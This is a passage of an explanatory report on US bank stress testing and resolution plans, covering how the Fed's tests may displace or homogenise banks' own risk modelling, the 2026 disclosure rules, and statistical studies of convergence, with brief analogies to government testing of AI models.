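The buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 12%. If the Fed's models project that the ratio will fall to 9% at its lowest, and the bank plans to pay $5 billion in dividends, its buffer is 3% for the fall plus 0.5% for the dividends, or 3.5%. This is added to a basic minimum of 4.5%, and the largest global banks face a further requirement (Emirates 24/7, *What are the Fed's bank stress tests and what's new this year?*, 2026). Leaving that further requirement aside, the bank needs a ratio of 8%, or $80 billion of capital. If it has less, it faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. A change in the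 Fed's models that cut the projected fall by a tenth of a percentage point would lower the bank's requirement by $1 billion.

In the company-run test, the bank runs the Fed's recession scenario through its own models. In the programme that Bernanke described, each large bank also had to write scenarios around its own weaknesses and project its losses and revenues over nine quarters. Supervisors then carried out a qualitative review, which covered how the bank had reached its numbers, its internal controls, the part its directors played, and whether the results affected its decisions about dividends.

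Bernanke wanted banks to think about their own risks because the Fed's scenarios could not include everything. Legal and operational losses, for example, are often specific to one company. A bank that processes all its payments on one ageing computer system needs to know how much money it would lose if that system failed for a week, and it can't estimate that from the national unemployment rates in a Fed scenario.

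However, the buffer formula does not include the bank's own estimate of its losses. A bank can lower its capital requirement by learning to predict the Fed's models, whereas improving its own models helps it understand its risks. The Fed's test therefore corresponds to the task that earns a bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

### How the banks' half shrank

The Fed ran the first official test in the spring of 2009, when investors did not know which large banks were solvent. It relied heavily on the banks' own numbers because it had no time to build independent models. Supervisors took estimates from 19 institutions, questioned and adjusted them, and told ten of the institutions to raise a total of $75 billion. William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, thought the adjustments were essential. He recalled in *U.S. Experience with Bank Stress Tests* (Dudley,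 2011) that every bank would have come out above average if supervisors had used the banks' first estimates, which means the banks' own testing was seriously biased without an outside check.

In 2011 the Fed reversed the arrangement, requiring each bank to model a scenario the Fed supplied while supervisors used their own estimates as a check. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the crisis, required both a Fed-run test and company-run tests, and by 2013 both were in operation. Congress and the Fed later cut back the company-run tests more than the Fed's.

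Banks with more than $10 billion in assets originally had to run their own stress tests, and those with $50 billion or more had to do so twice a year. In 2018, Congress amended the law to require company-run tests only "on a periodic basis" and only from bank holding companies with at least $250 billion. The Fed's rules also cover banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion if they have at least $75 billion in cross-border activity, short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure. Under the Fed's 2019 rules, the largest and most international of these banks run their own test every year, and the others every second year. The Fed itself still tests banks with at least $100 billion, generally every second year for the smallest.

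A bank with $60 billion in assets therefore had to run its own stress test in 2013 but doesn't have to now. If it stopped testing, the Fed's test probably isn't the reason, because the Fed no longer tests banks of that size either. A simple count of banks running their own tests would show a large fall after 2018, but displacement would explain little of it.

The Fed also dropped one of its two adverse scenarios. It still published results for both in 2019, but by 2025 its framework had a baseline and a single severe recession. With only one recession to prepare for, a bank has slightly more reason to arrange its business around that scenario.

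The most important change for the banks' own models probably came in 2020. Until then, the Fed could block a bank's dividends for poor capital planning, even if the bank had enough capital. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recounts that banks criticised this assessment as subjective, and that the Fed turned it into an ordinary supervisory exam when it introduced the stress capital buffer. Michael Barr was the Fed's vice chair for supervision from 2022 until early 2025 and has remained a governor. He thinks in retrospect that the change may have made the exercise less valuable, because it limited the Fed's freedom to consider what was unusual about each firm.

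After 2020, the Fed could no longer object to a bank's dividends because the bank's models were poor, and it used its own estimate directly in setting the bank's capital requirement. If banks did less of their own modelling afterward, either change could explain it.

| Feature | In the 2010s | Under the rules of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must run a company-run test | Banks with more than $10 billion in assets | Generally banks with at least $250 billion |
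| How often | Twice a year for banks with $50 billion or more | Yearly for the largest, every second year for the rest |
| Adverse recession scenarios from the Fed | Two | One |
| Consequence of poor capital planning | The Fed could block dividends | Criticism in an ordinary supervisory exam |
| The Fed's models | Partial descriptions | Full documentation, with public comment on material changes |
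| Effect of the Fed's estimate | Grounds for blocking dividends | Sets the capital buffer, using a two-year average from 2028 |

### From homework to monoculture

Dudley defended the 2011 design by arguing that if the Fed only ran its own tests and told banks in detail how to perform them, it would be like a parent who shows a child how to solve every homework problem. The parent would never find out whether the child could do the work alone.

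Dudley was describing what the supervisor would fail to learn under an arrangement that the Fed did not have, not claiming that outside tests make firms lazy. His argument supports making firms run their own tests and then grading their work. It is little evidence of whether firms would otherwise have stopped testing.

Bernanke's 2013 warning was closer to a claim of displacement. When bankers complained that the Fed's models were a "black box", he replied that if the Fed revealed more about them, banks might see less benefit in keeping independent risk systems and adopt the Fed's models instead, which would make the test easier to pass. He called the result a "model monoculture", whose shared blind spots Rhee and Dogra later analysed. He added that the differences between the Fed's results and the banks' own were informative and would be lost.

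Copying the official model can be dangerous even when that model is as good as any other. Suppose each of ten banks has a model with a 20% chance of missing some new risk. If the models err independently, two banks miss the risk on average, and the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If all ten copy one model, two still miss it on average, but the chance that all ten do is 20%. Real models don't err independently, since analysts fit them to the same past recessions, so the true difference is smaller. A bank with a poor model might even gain by copying the Fed's. The danger is to the banking system as a whole, which is one reason not to expect a single bank to take it into account.

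The Fed made this argument part of its policy. In its notice on model disclosure, the Federal Reserve (2019) agreed to publish important equations, loss rates for groups of similar loans, and portfolios of hypothetical loans with the losses its models assigned to them. It refused to publish the models in full for two reasons. Banks could alter their businesses to do better in the test without becoming safer. They might also use models like the Fed's instead of building their own capacity to identify and manage risk, and so miss risks specific to them. The Fed cited Til Schuermann for the idea of a monoculture. He had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* a few weeks before Bernanke's speech that the stress tests added risk to the financial system.

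The Fed, which ran the test, clearly stated the displacement argument here, but it wrote only about what full disclosure "could" do and gave no example of a bank that had abandoned a model.

One of the twelve comment letters on the proposal cited a study of how full disclosure had made an earlier stress test ineffective. A US regulator had disclosed the full model behind its test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage companies. Barr has used the same example, saying that the test became formulaic and failed to capture growing risks before the 2008 crisis. The case is good evidence that an official test can become outdated if its operators can't easily change it. It would be relevant to displacement only if the two companies had also let their own testing decline because of the official test.

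Kevin Dowd, an economist critical of regulators' risk models, claimed in a 2014 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Fed's models were already eliminating diversity among banks despite the secrecy. One plausible mechanism is the Fed's qualitative review. The Fed compared banks with one another to identify best practice, and after the 2011 exercise it sent each of them a detailed list of improvements. Banks that wanted to please their examiners had a reason to copy what the examiners admired elsewhere. The review could therefore have kept banks modelling while making their models more alike. Showing this would require comparing banks' internal models over time. Outsiders can't do that directly, but they can compare the loss estimates that banks publish, as some of the statistical studies do.

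Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, made the most direct prediction when the Fed's board proposed in October 2025 to publish its models in full and take public comment on them. The sixth of his ten objections was that banks would probably invest less in their own risk management. They would concentrate on the Fed's models and the limited range of conditions that could appear in its scenarios, and might become worse at finding risks independently. Barr blamed the test's predictability in general, so keeping the models secret would not be enough to fully address his objection.

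He also gave an example of banks tailoring their decisions to the test. In the late 2010s some of them bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were short-term, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They cut some banks' projected losses in the test by billions of dollars. But in a real downturn the banks would have had to keep renewing the hedges as the price rose sharply, so the hedges offered little protection.

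Banks bought these hedges while the Fed's models were still largely secret. They only needed to know roughly what the scenario would look like. The hedges are evidence that banks actually gamed the official test, but a bank can do that while maintaining excellent models of its own, and may even need good models to find the cheapest way to do it.

Barr, the official most worried about displacement, also believes that the earlier, less predictable stress tests led banks to do better work of their own. He said in September 2025 that large banks had become meaningfully better at measuring and managing their risks since the crisis, and that the stress test had contributed directly. The Fed's board made a similar claim about company-run tests in its 2025 proposal, which Barr opposed.

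These officials saw confidential information about banks, so their belief that banks would copy a published model deserves weight. But they also had their own reasons to prefer secrecy, which leaves a regulator freer to change its test. They did not publicly offer evidence that would settle the question, such as how many risk modellers a bank employed before and after a change, or which scenarios it stopped running.

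### The banks' case against secrecy

In December 2024 five business groups sued the Fed over the secrecy of its models and the lack of public comment on its scenarios. The Bank Policy Institute's *Complaint* (2024) lists JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and other tested banks as members of the institute, and these banks would benefit from lower capital requirements. But the plaintiffs did not ask the court to abolish the stress test or the buffer, and much of their argument does not depend on how much capital is required.

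Their legal case starts from the fact that the test sets a binding requirement. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them. The plaintiffs argued that the models and scenarios work as rules, so the Fed should follow that process for them. They also argued that due process forbids an agency to restrict what a company does with its money under standards the company can't see. They called the Fed's 2019 and 2020 decisions arbitrary, saying it had not properly answered earlier requests for openness.

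Their practical complaint was that a bank's capital requirement could change by billions of dollars from one year to the next for no evident reason. Banks then held extra capital in case the Fed's models changed, which left them less to lend. On this account, secrecy also made banks attend to the Fed's view of risk, because they had to guess how its models worked.

That point complicates the argument for secrecy, because the bankers' frustrated efforts to anticipate the Fed's findings, which Bernanke had already mentioned, take analysts' time. Publishing the models could free some of those analysts for the bank's own work, but it could equally lead the bank to decide it needs less of that work. Disclosure might therefore reduce displacement by freeing staff time while increasing it by letting banks copy the Fed's models, and nobody can tell from the arguments alone which effect is larger.

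The plaintiffs answered the Fed's fear of gaming by arguing that supervisors could deal with artificial manoeuvres when they saw them. Barr confirms that supervisors eventually did so with the macro hedges. The plaintiffs also argued that a regulator should want banks to conform to a legal standard, and that if a bank can improve its result without reducing its risk, the model has a flaw that outside experts could help fix once they can see the model.

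The last answer is persuasive when the people who find a flaw have a reason to report it. Barr objects that banks will report the flaws that raise their capital requirements but not those that lower them. Years of such comments would then weaken the test. Academics and public-interest groups can comment too, as some did on the Fed's 2017 disclosure proposal, but they have much less money at stake than the banks.

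Even if a secret test is harder to game and does more to preserve firms' own modelling, a company may still have a fair due-process claim to know the standard that restricts it. An AI developer would have much the same complaint if it could not release a model because the model had failed an undisclosed government test.

Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, has defended disclosure as a way to improve the test. In February 2026 she said public feedback would let the Fed correct deficiencies in its models and make them fairer and more effective. She has also argued for averaging results over two years to steady banks' requirements, the ABA Banking Journal reported while that proposal was pending. If she is right, banks would face fewer arbitrary changes and could plan further ahead. In its 2025 proposal, the board likewise argued that banks would better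 understand how much capital a new line of business would require.

### The rules of September 2026

In *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024), published the day before the lawsuit was filed, the Federal Reserve Board promised to seek comment on major changes to the test. The plaintiffs welcomed this but sued anyway, saying that their time to challenge some of the earlier decisions would run out in February 2025. The board proposed the two-year averaging in April 2025 and proposed disclosing its models and scenarios that October.

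In February 2026 the board froze banks' existing buffers until 2027 so it could calculate new ones with models that had been through public comment. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), calling the frozen levels outdated. He also dissented from the year's scenarios, because the board had changed the models in several ways that made the test less severe without making other changes that would have kept it realistic.

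The 2026 test did not affect any bank's capital requirement. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in June that all 32 banks stayed above the minimum capital ratio despite more than $708 billion in projected loan losses, and that their combined ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points.

The 2026 stress test was unusual in having no capital consequences. If high stakes draw analysts away from a bank's own testing, some of them should have gone back to it that year. But banks knew the stakes would return in 2027, and in the meantime they had a large set of newly published models to study. Finding no change in banks' own testing in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that high stakes don't displace it.

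Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026. The rules largely follow the 2025 proposals. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report. The rules also settle the models for the 2027 test. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss.

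From 2028 the Fed will average a bank's two most recent results when it calculates the buffer. It chose 2028 so that the average would include only results from models that had been open to public comment. It expects the rules as a whole to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about 50% without materially changing the total capital required.

Simple arithmetic shows how averaging could produce a cut of that size. Let x be a bank's result in each year. Without averaging, the buffer changes by

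x(this year) − x(last year)

and with averaging it changes by

½ × [x(this year) − x(two years ago)]

If results vary independently around a steady level, results two years apart typically differ by as much as results one year apart, so the swings halve. If changes in a bank's risk persist, results drift further apart over two years and the swings shrink by less. The reduction would be about 29% if every change were permanent and unrelated to the one before.

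Averaging does little to change the reward for gaming the test. A bank that finds a way to cut one year's projected loss by a point would lower its buffer by half a point in each of two years. The risk of copying comes from the disclosure rules rather than from averaging. If averaging makes banks' own testing better or worse, it will probably do so by making their planning steadier.

Barr cast the only vote against the rules. He said they would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed the rules, arguing that openness would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital prudently. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wanted the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements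 and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

Barr had proposed something similar in 2025. Under his plan, the Fed would set capital buffers by fixed rules, raising them enough to keep total capital the same, and use the stress test only for supervision. The Fed would then not be legally required to publish its models. It could change them quickly and test many scenarios, as it had under Barr with exploratory tests of stagflation and of the failure of large non-bank firms. He conceded that fixed buffers would reflect each bank's risks less closely.

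The rules are still changing. When the board adopted them, it also opened a 60-day comment period on better models of banks' non-interest income, to capture differences between their businesses. The 2027 test will be the first to set requirements under the new system, so any decline in banks' own modelling, which Barr predicted, has had little time to appear.

### Staff costs and capital costs

Building a stress test takes people and data. Bernanke said the Fed exempted banks with $10 billion or less in assets because they could not reasonably be expected to have the resources that larger banks devoted to the work. The Fed's 2025 proposal would change the forms that tested banks fill in, dropping some items and adding others.

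The large banks and the Fed, however, were mainly disputing the cost of capital. The plaintiffs alleged that the stress-test process cost individual companies billions of dollars a year by affecting how much capital they had to hold. The plaintiffs had a strong incentive to choose a high figure, and the figure does not measure how many analysts worked on the tests.

Still, a bank can gain far more from a smaller capital buffer than it spends on modellers' salaries. The invented bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets might spend $40 million a year on a team of 100 modellers. Cutting its buffer by half a point would free $5 billion of capital. If capital costs the bank five percentage points a year more than borrowing, that is worth $250 million a year, about six times the cost of the team. The bank could easily pay for one team to study the Fed's models and another to study its own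 risks. If it neglected the second team, it would probably be because its managers saw no use for that team's findings.

The new process may put more strain on the Fed's staff. Every year they will have to publish scenarios and material model changes, read and answer the comments, and still run the test on time. Barr doubted that the existing staff could realistically do all this. A government institute testing AI models under similar rules would have the same problem, and the people it needed would be scarce whatever salary it offered.

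## What statistical studies of stress-tested banks found

Fed officials' statements about banks copying the official test were mostly predictions. Researchers have since looked for signs of copying in share prices, loan portfolios and published loss estimates. They found that tested banks became more alike in some ways, but not all of these involve the banks' own testing.

Banks can converge in their holdings, by making the same kinds of loans and buying the same kinds of securities, or in their models, by estimating the risk of a given loan in the same way. They can also spend less on their own risk work, by employing fewer modellers or running fewer scenarios. Any of these can happen without the others. Two banks might both cut their lending on commercial property because it fares badly in the Fed's test, while each keeps a large team and a distinctive model. Or they might hold different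 loans but buy the same software to assess them. Lower spending would count as displacement if the official test caused it, and so would copying the Fed's model in place of an independent one. Similar holdings would not count, although they might be a symptom of displacement.

### How well a bank could guess its result

A bank can tailor its business to a test only if it can roughly predict the outcome. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the Fed's projected losses for 18 large banks from one test to the next. Projected dollar losses by bank and loan type had a correlation of 0.96 between the 2012 and 2013 tests and 0.99 between the 2013 and 2014 tests (1 is a perfect correlation).

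Those figures overstate how predictable the losses were, because a bank with ten times as many mortgages as another will lose roughly ten times as much every year. The correlation for losses as a share of loans, a fairer measure, rose from 0.58 to 0.74. Without one extreme figure for Goldman Sachs, it rose from 0.84 to 0.90. By 2014 a bank could predict its loss rate on credit cards almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but its rate on second mortgages much less well (0.41).

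In 2014 the Fed also published results for two recessions instead of one. Both produced nearly the same pattern of losses across kinds of loan, although the Fed defined each with 252 numbers (28 economic variables over nine quarters) and the patterns could easily have differed. When Glasserman and Tangirala plotted each bank's loss rates in the harsher recession against those in the milder one, a straight line accounted for 96% of the variation at the average bank. At Bank of America, losses on every kind of loan were a little over 25% worse in the harsher recession. A second recession that just scales up the first adds very little information about which loans a bank has misjudged. According to a Risk.net article, *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, a 2017 paper from the Office of Financial Research, the Treasury office that also published the 2015 study, found the same for the tests of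 2015 to 2017. Nobody can repeat the comparison on recent tests, because they use only one severe recession.

Glasserman and Tangirala point out that a bank's results should stay much the same if its loans change slowly and the Fed's scenarios change little. These findings are therefore not evidence that banks exploited the test.

Some evidence suggests that banks used the Fed's figures to plan their dividends. Gutierrez Gallardo, Schuermann and Duane (2016), in *Stress testing convergence*, found that large investment banks finished the 2015 test only 0.2 percentage points above one of the capital minimums. They think stable results let banks estimate the Fed's figure and hold less spare capital. But Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley first proposed payouts that were too large and had to submit smaller plans, so they had not predicted the result very accurately.

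### Tested banks came to hold similar things

Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021), in *United They Fall*, start from a model in which a bank can hold two risky assets. Each exposes the bank to economy-wide risk, which the regulator's test covers, and to a risk that only the bank knows about. Banks differ in how well they choose and monitor each asset. A bank that manages risk for its own sake cares about both kinds of risk, while a bank that mainly wants to pass the test cares mostly about the kind it measures.

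For example, suppose loans of type A have a risk of 6 from the economy, which the test measures, and a hidden risk of 2, while type B has 3 and 6. A bank that counts both risks compares 8 with 9, which are so close that it will probably favour whichever type it is better at. A bank that counts only the tested risk compares 6 with 3, so even banks that are good at A move into B. The banks become more alike and take on more total risk, much of it hidden from the regulator. In Gandhi and Purnanandam's model, this happens when the economy accounts for enough of the assets' total risk and the capital requirement is tight enough.

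They then measured how closely bank share prices moved together, after removing market-wide movements. The average correlation between pairs of banks was between 0.01 and 0.10 from 1987 to 2008, and between 0.10 and 0.15 from 2009 to 2013. It had reached about 0.40 by the end of 2019. To see how much of this came from stress tests, they compared banks with more than $10 billion in assets, which had to undergo some kind of test, with smaller banks, which did not. After 2013, the correlation rose by 0.08 to 0.10 more among the tested banks, after controlling for size and leverage.

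That gap is much smaller than the overall rise of at least 0.25. Gandhi and Purnanandam describe the pattern as absent in untested banks, but if the two figures are comparable, those banks must also have become much more alike, for some reason other than the tests.

Share prices measure what banks own only indirectly, but the tested banks' assets and sources of income also became more similar to one another than those of untested banks did. Gandhi and Purnanandam built an index to move independently of the variables in the test. The most important finding for firm-specific risk is that tested banks became more exposed to this index after 2013 than untested banks did, as one would expect if they were moving into risks that the test missed.

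Several other things changed in the same years, including monetary policy, the growth of index funds and other banking rules. Gandhi and Purnanandam reply that these could explain the result only if they affected tested banks alone, and only after 2013. That seems too strict, because a change that affected tested banks somewhat more than the others would also produce a gap.

Their better answer is that after a bank failed the test, its share price moved more like those of other tested banks, and index funds had no obvious reason to treat it differently then. But Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues note that most failures were due to poor internal processes, not too little capital. A failed bank may therefore have become more like its peers by adopting practices its examiners preferred, rather than by buying assets that fared better in the Fed's models.

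The correlation also rose among the smaller tested banks, which ran the test themselves instead of facing one run by the Fed. Their regulators supplied the scenarios, so a shared scenario may be enough to make firms more alike even when each uses its own model. The four risks that the EU Code names might have a similar effect on AI developers.

Bräuning and Fillat (2020), in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, also found that tested banks' portfolios had become more similar since 2011. Covas (2024), summarising their results for Congress in *Testimony of Francisco Covas*, reports that banks that did badly in the test changed their portfolios to resemble those of banks that did well. Each bank's portfolio became more diversified, but the large banks' combined portfolio became more concentrated. Covas also cites Cortés and colleagues (2020), who found that the banks most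 affected by the tests raised their rates on small-business loans and shifted towards safer ones. Covas, who presents these changes as drawbacks, is head of research at the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that later sued the Fed.

They may be partly what the Fed intended. If the test correctly rates a type of loan as high-risk, a bank with an excellent model of its own would avoid those loans too.

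### Whether the banks' loss estimates followed the Fed's

Since 2013, the largest banks and the Fed have both published estimates of how much each bank would lose in the same hypothetical recession. If banks were copying the Fed's models, their estimates should have moved closer to the Fed's.

The gap between the Fed's and the banks' own projections of combined losses shrank from about $58 billion in the 2014 stress test to about $40 billion in 2015. Hirtle, Kovner and McKay (2014), in *Becoming More Alike?*, compared the 2014 figures for the 18 largest banks on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The Fed projected a loss of $188 billion, after counting revenue, and the banks projected about $130 billion. In 2015 the figures were about $200 billion and $160 billion, according to the same blog's *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (2015) (a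 BHC is a bank holding company).

Most of the gap's narrowing since 2013 came from revenue estimates. For loan losses alone, the gap grew by $20 billion from 2013 to 2014, then returned to roughly its 2013 size in 2015.

Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues compared loss rates instead of dollar amounts for the same 18 banks and found more convergence. The table gives the share of loans that the Fed and the banks each expected the banks to lose over nine quarters. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

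| Type of loan | Fed, 2013 | Fed, 2015 | Banks, 2013 | Banks, 2015 | Gap, 2013 (points) | Gap, 2015 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loans | 7.5% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 4.6% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| First mortgages | 6.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Commercial and industrial | 6.9% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Commercial property | 8.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Credit cards | 16.7% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 13.7% | 1.4 | −0.6 |

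The overall gap narrowed because the Fed's estimate fell faster than the banks' estimates, which started lower and also fell. Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues take the narrower gap as a sign that the banks' models were adapting to the Fed's, but they also think that both sets of estimates fell mainly because the loans had improved.

Some copying could still have occurred. The Fed's overall loss rate fell by a fifth. If the banks' rate had also fallen by a fifth, it would have reached about 4.2%, leaving a gap of about 1.8 points. Better loans alone would therefore produce slightly more than half of the narrowing. Copying could explain the rest, but so could a difference in how the models treat good loans. Commercial property is a clearer case, because the Fed's estimate rose while the banks' fell.

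The gap between the Fed's loss estimate and a bank's can change from year to year even if neither changes its model, because the scenario changes. Suppose the Fed's model adds two points of losses for each point that unemployment rises, and the bank's model adds one. The estimates will differ by four points in a year when the scenario has unemployment rising by four points, and by five points if it rises by five the next year.

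Results for individual banks are more informative than totals. Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?* (2015) used every bank in the tests of 2013 to 2015 and fitted an equation of this form, along with an adjustment for each year:

bank's estimate this year = a × (bank's estimate last year) + b × (Fed's estimate last year)

A bank that copied the Fed would have a large b. The estimates of a were positive and statistically significant for loan losses, revenue and overall income, while those of b were much smaller and not significant for any of them. A further test was whether banks moved towards the Fed after a year in which the two had disagreed. They did for revenue, although the earlier gap explained little of the movement. The effect was not significant for loan losses or overall income. When the Fed had projected a higher loan-loss rate than a bank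 did, the bank's next projection fell almost half the time.

This is the most direct evidence on copying, and it suggests that banks kept their own loan-loss models. But it covers only two yearly changes for each bank, so it could easily miss slow copying, and it would miss any copying before 2013. The banks also had only partial descriptions of the Fed's models then, whereas under the 2026 rules banks can read the models in full.

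### When the bank's own model is the official one

In the European Union, the banks' own models produce the official result. *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) explains that the European Banking Authority supplies a recession scenario, each bank projects its losses over three years, and supervisors check the projections against their own estimates. This gives a bank less reason to copy the supervisors' model, but a reason to make its own more lenient.

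*Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) examines whether banks lowered their projected losses by changing their models between the 2014 and 2016 stress tests. Niepmann and Stebunovs used detailed loss rates published by the European Banking Authority to infer how each bank's projected losses responded to the economy. They then estimated what each bank would have projected in 2016 with its 2014 model and compared that with what it reported, allowing for changes in its loans. For instance, if a bank's 2014 model would have projected losses of 3% in 2016 but the bank reported 2.2%, its model changes lowered projected losses by 0.8 percentage points.

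The banks whose projected losses rose most under the new scenarios also got the largest reductions from changing their models. The changes were bigger at banks that relied more on internal ratings of their borrowers. Legitimate revisions to improve accuracy would not normally reduce losses most where the new scenarios had raised them most. However, errors in the inferred models could produce some of the same pattern. If the researchers overestimated how sensitive a bank's 2014 model was, they would expect too large a loss in 2016, and the bank would seem to have softened a model it hadn't changed.

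Other evidence suggests that these projections were still useful. *Back-testing European stress tests* (2017), by Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, combined the banks' estimates with the actual path of the economy to predict the banks' losses, then compared the predictions with the actual losses. The predictions were good, with no bias detected for the European Union as a whole, although banks in countries with weaker banking systems seem to have underestimated their exposure. Both findings can be true, since a bank can understate its projected losses somewhat and still have a fairly accurate model.

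The European results suggest that giving official weight to a firm's own test can also damage that test. American banks had little to gain from distorting their loss estimates, because the Fed mostly relied on its own estimates. An AI developer would be in the European banks' position if permission to release a model depended on its internal evaluations.

### Spending on the banks' own risk work

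Studies of holdings and loss estimates don't show whether banks spent less on their own risk work, because they don't track modellers, budgets or abandoned scenarios. Accounts from people close to the tests point mostly towards more spending, at least at first. Glasserman and Tangirala observe that a bank has to invest heavily in staff and information technology in its first year of testing. They add that the work later becomes more routine, and that consultants and software firms earn money by standardising it.

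Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues say that large banks' risk management improved markedly after the annual reviews began, partly because of "a veritable explosion of models". They give no figures, and two of them, Schuermann and Duane, were partners at Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that advises banks on stress testing. A bank could also build hundreds of models for the official exercise while fewer of its staff looked for risks outside it. Feldberg and Metrick (2021), in *Stress Tests and Policy*, report that supervisors also believe the reviews substantially improved risk management and governance. Supervisors have access to banks' internal information, but they were judging their own programme.

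The penalty for poor internal work is easier to measure. In 2014 the Fed rejected Citigroup's capital plan because of weak internal processes, and Citigroup's shares fell by 6.1% in three days, compared with 1.4% for the average tested bank. Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues put the difference at $7.1 billion of market value. The invented bank's $40 million team of modellers would cost less than 1% of that. This is a single case, and investors were probably reacting in part to the loss of the planned payouts, but it shows that a bank could have a strong financial reason to invest in its own risk work while the Fed could still block dividends over weak internal processes.

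The 2018 law that released many banks from running their own tests could help measure what happened to spending. The most useful comparison is between released banks just above $100 billion in assets, which the Fed still tests, and those just below, which it doesn't. If the larger banks cut their modelling teams more, they may have been relying on the Fed. If both groups cut equally, they had probably been testing only because the law required it. Gandhi and Purnanandam had data up to 2020, but they counted every bank above $10 billion as tested throughout, so they did not check whether the released banks behaved differently.

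That comparison would need staff numbers or lists of internal models, which banks don't normally publish. The public loss estimates have also become less useful for detecting copying. Only the eight largest banks must now run their own test every year, according to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, so the estimates for most other banks have gaps or have stopped.

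## What resolution plans showed about firm-written documents

Unlike the Fed's stress test, a resolution plan (or living will) requires each bank to write about itself, including which of its parts another bank could buy, which computer systems those parts share, and what might go wrong if it failed next week. Almost all the information in the plan is therefore specific to that bank. Yet the first plans were not useful, which suggests that asking firms to write about their own risks is not enough to draw out what they know.

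### Who writes the plans and who reads them

American rules require two kinds of plan. The first, under Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, covers the whole company, including the holding company at the top, its banks, and other businesses such as securities trading. The company has to explain how it could go through bankruptcy quickly, without public support or serious harm to the financial system. It sends the plan to the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks.

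If the two agencies jointly decide that a plan is not credible, the company must submit a better one, which may include changes to its business or structure. If it doesn't, the agencies can impose tougher capital rules or limit its growth, and eventually order it to sell parts of its business.

The other kind of plan covers only the insured bank inside the company. The FDIC has required it under its own rule since 2012. When an insured bank fails, it goes to the FDIC rather than through bankruptcy. The FDIC sells it or runs it as a "bridge bank" until it finds buyers, and the plan should help with that work. The FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (2024) explains that the agency wants to hear from the banks because it benefits from each bank's knowledge of itself, and because no one approach suits banks that range from credit card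 lenders to the American arms of foreign groups.

### The findings of 2014 and 2016

The largest companies filed their first Dodd-Frank plans in 2012. In August 2014 the Fed and the FDIC told 11 of them that their second plans relied on unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, trading partners and regulators would behave. The companies had also failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes needed for an orderly failure. The FDIC's board found the plans not credible, but the Fed did not join that finding, so the legal penalties did not apply.

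A bank that writes its own plan has good reason to make convenient assumptions. If it writes that foreign regulators will cooperate, it doesn't have to do anything more, but if it writes that they might freeze its local subsidiary's cash, it will probably have to keep more cash elsewhere, which costs money. European banks had a similar reason to soften the models they used in their official stress test.

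In April 2016 the Fed and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Fed found Morgan Stanley's not credible.

Wells Fargo's case shows what a review can add. The agencies named three deficiencies, in governance, shared services and "legal entity rationalization". Shared services are the technology, staff and payment systems that several parts of a bank use and that must keep running if one part fails. Legal entity rationalization means arranging subsidiaries so that a buyer could take one business without the rest. Wells Fargo had until October 1 to fix all three deficiencies. In December the agencies decided that it had fixed only the governance problem and barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries.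 They accepted a further revision in April 2017 and lifted the restrictions.

Wells Fargo wrote both the rejected plans and the accepted one. In between, reviewers told the bank what was wrong, set a deadline and imposed a penalty. The bank presumably had staff who knew which subsidiaries depended on which systems, but it may never have put that knowledge together in one place. If so, the requirement produced information about the bank that it could use itself, adding to its internal work instead of displacing it.

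### How the plans grew alike

Detailed feedback may also have made the plans more alike, as the Fed's qualitative review may have done with banks' risk models. By 2024, all the American banking groups that regulators class as globally important planned to fail in the same way, according to the FDIC. Under this strategy, called single point of entry, only the parent company goes bankrupt while its main subsidiaries stay open. Suppose a banking subsidiary loses $40 billion and its parent has $100 billion in reserve, which it raised by selling shares and long-term bonds. The parent passes $40 billion to the subsidiary and enters bankruptcy. The parent's shareholders and bondholders bear the loss, and depositors keep using their accounts.

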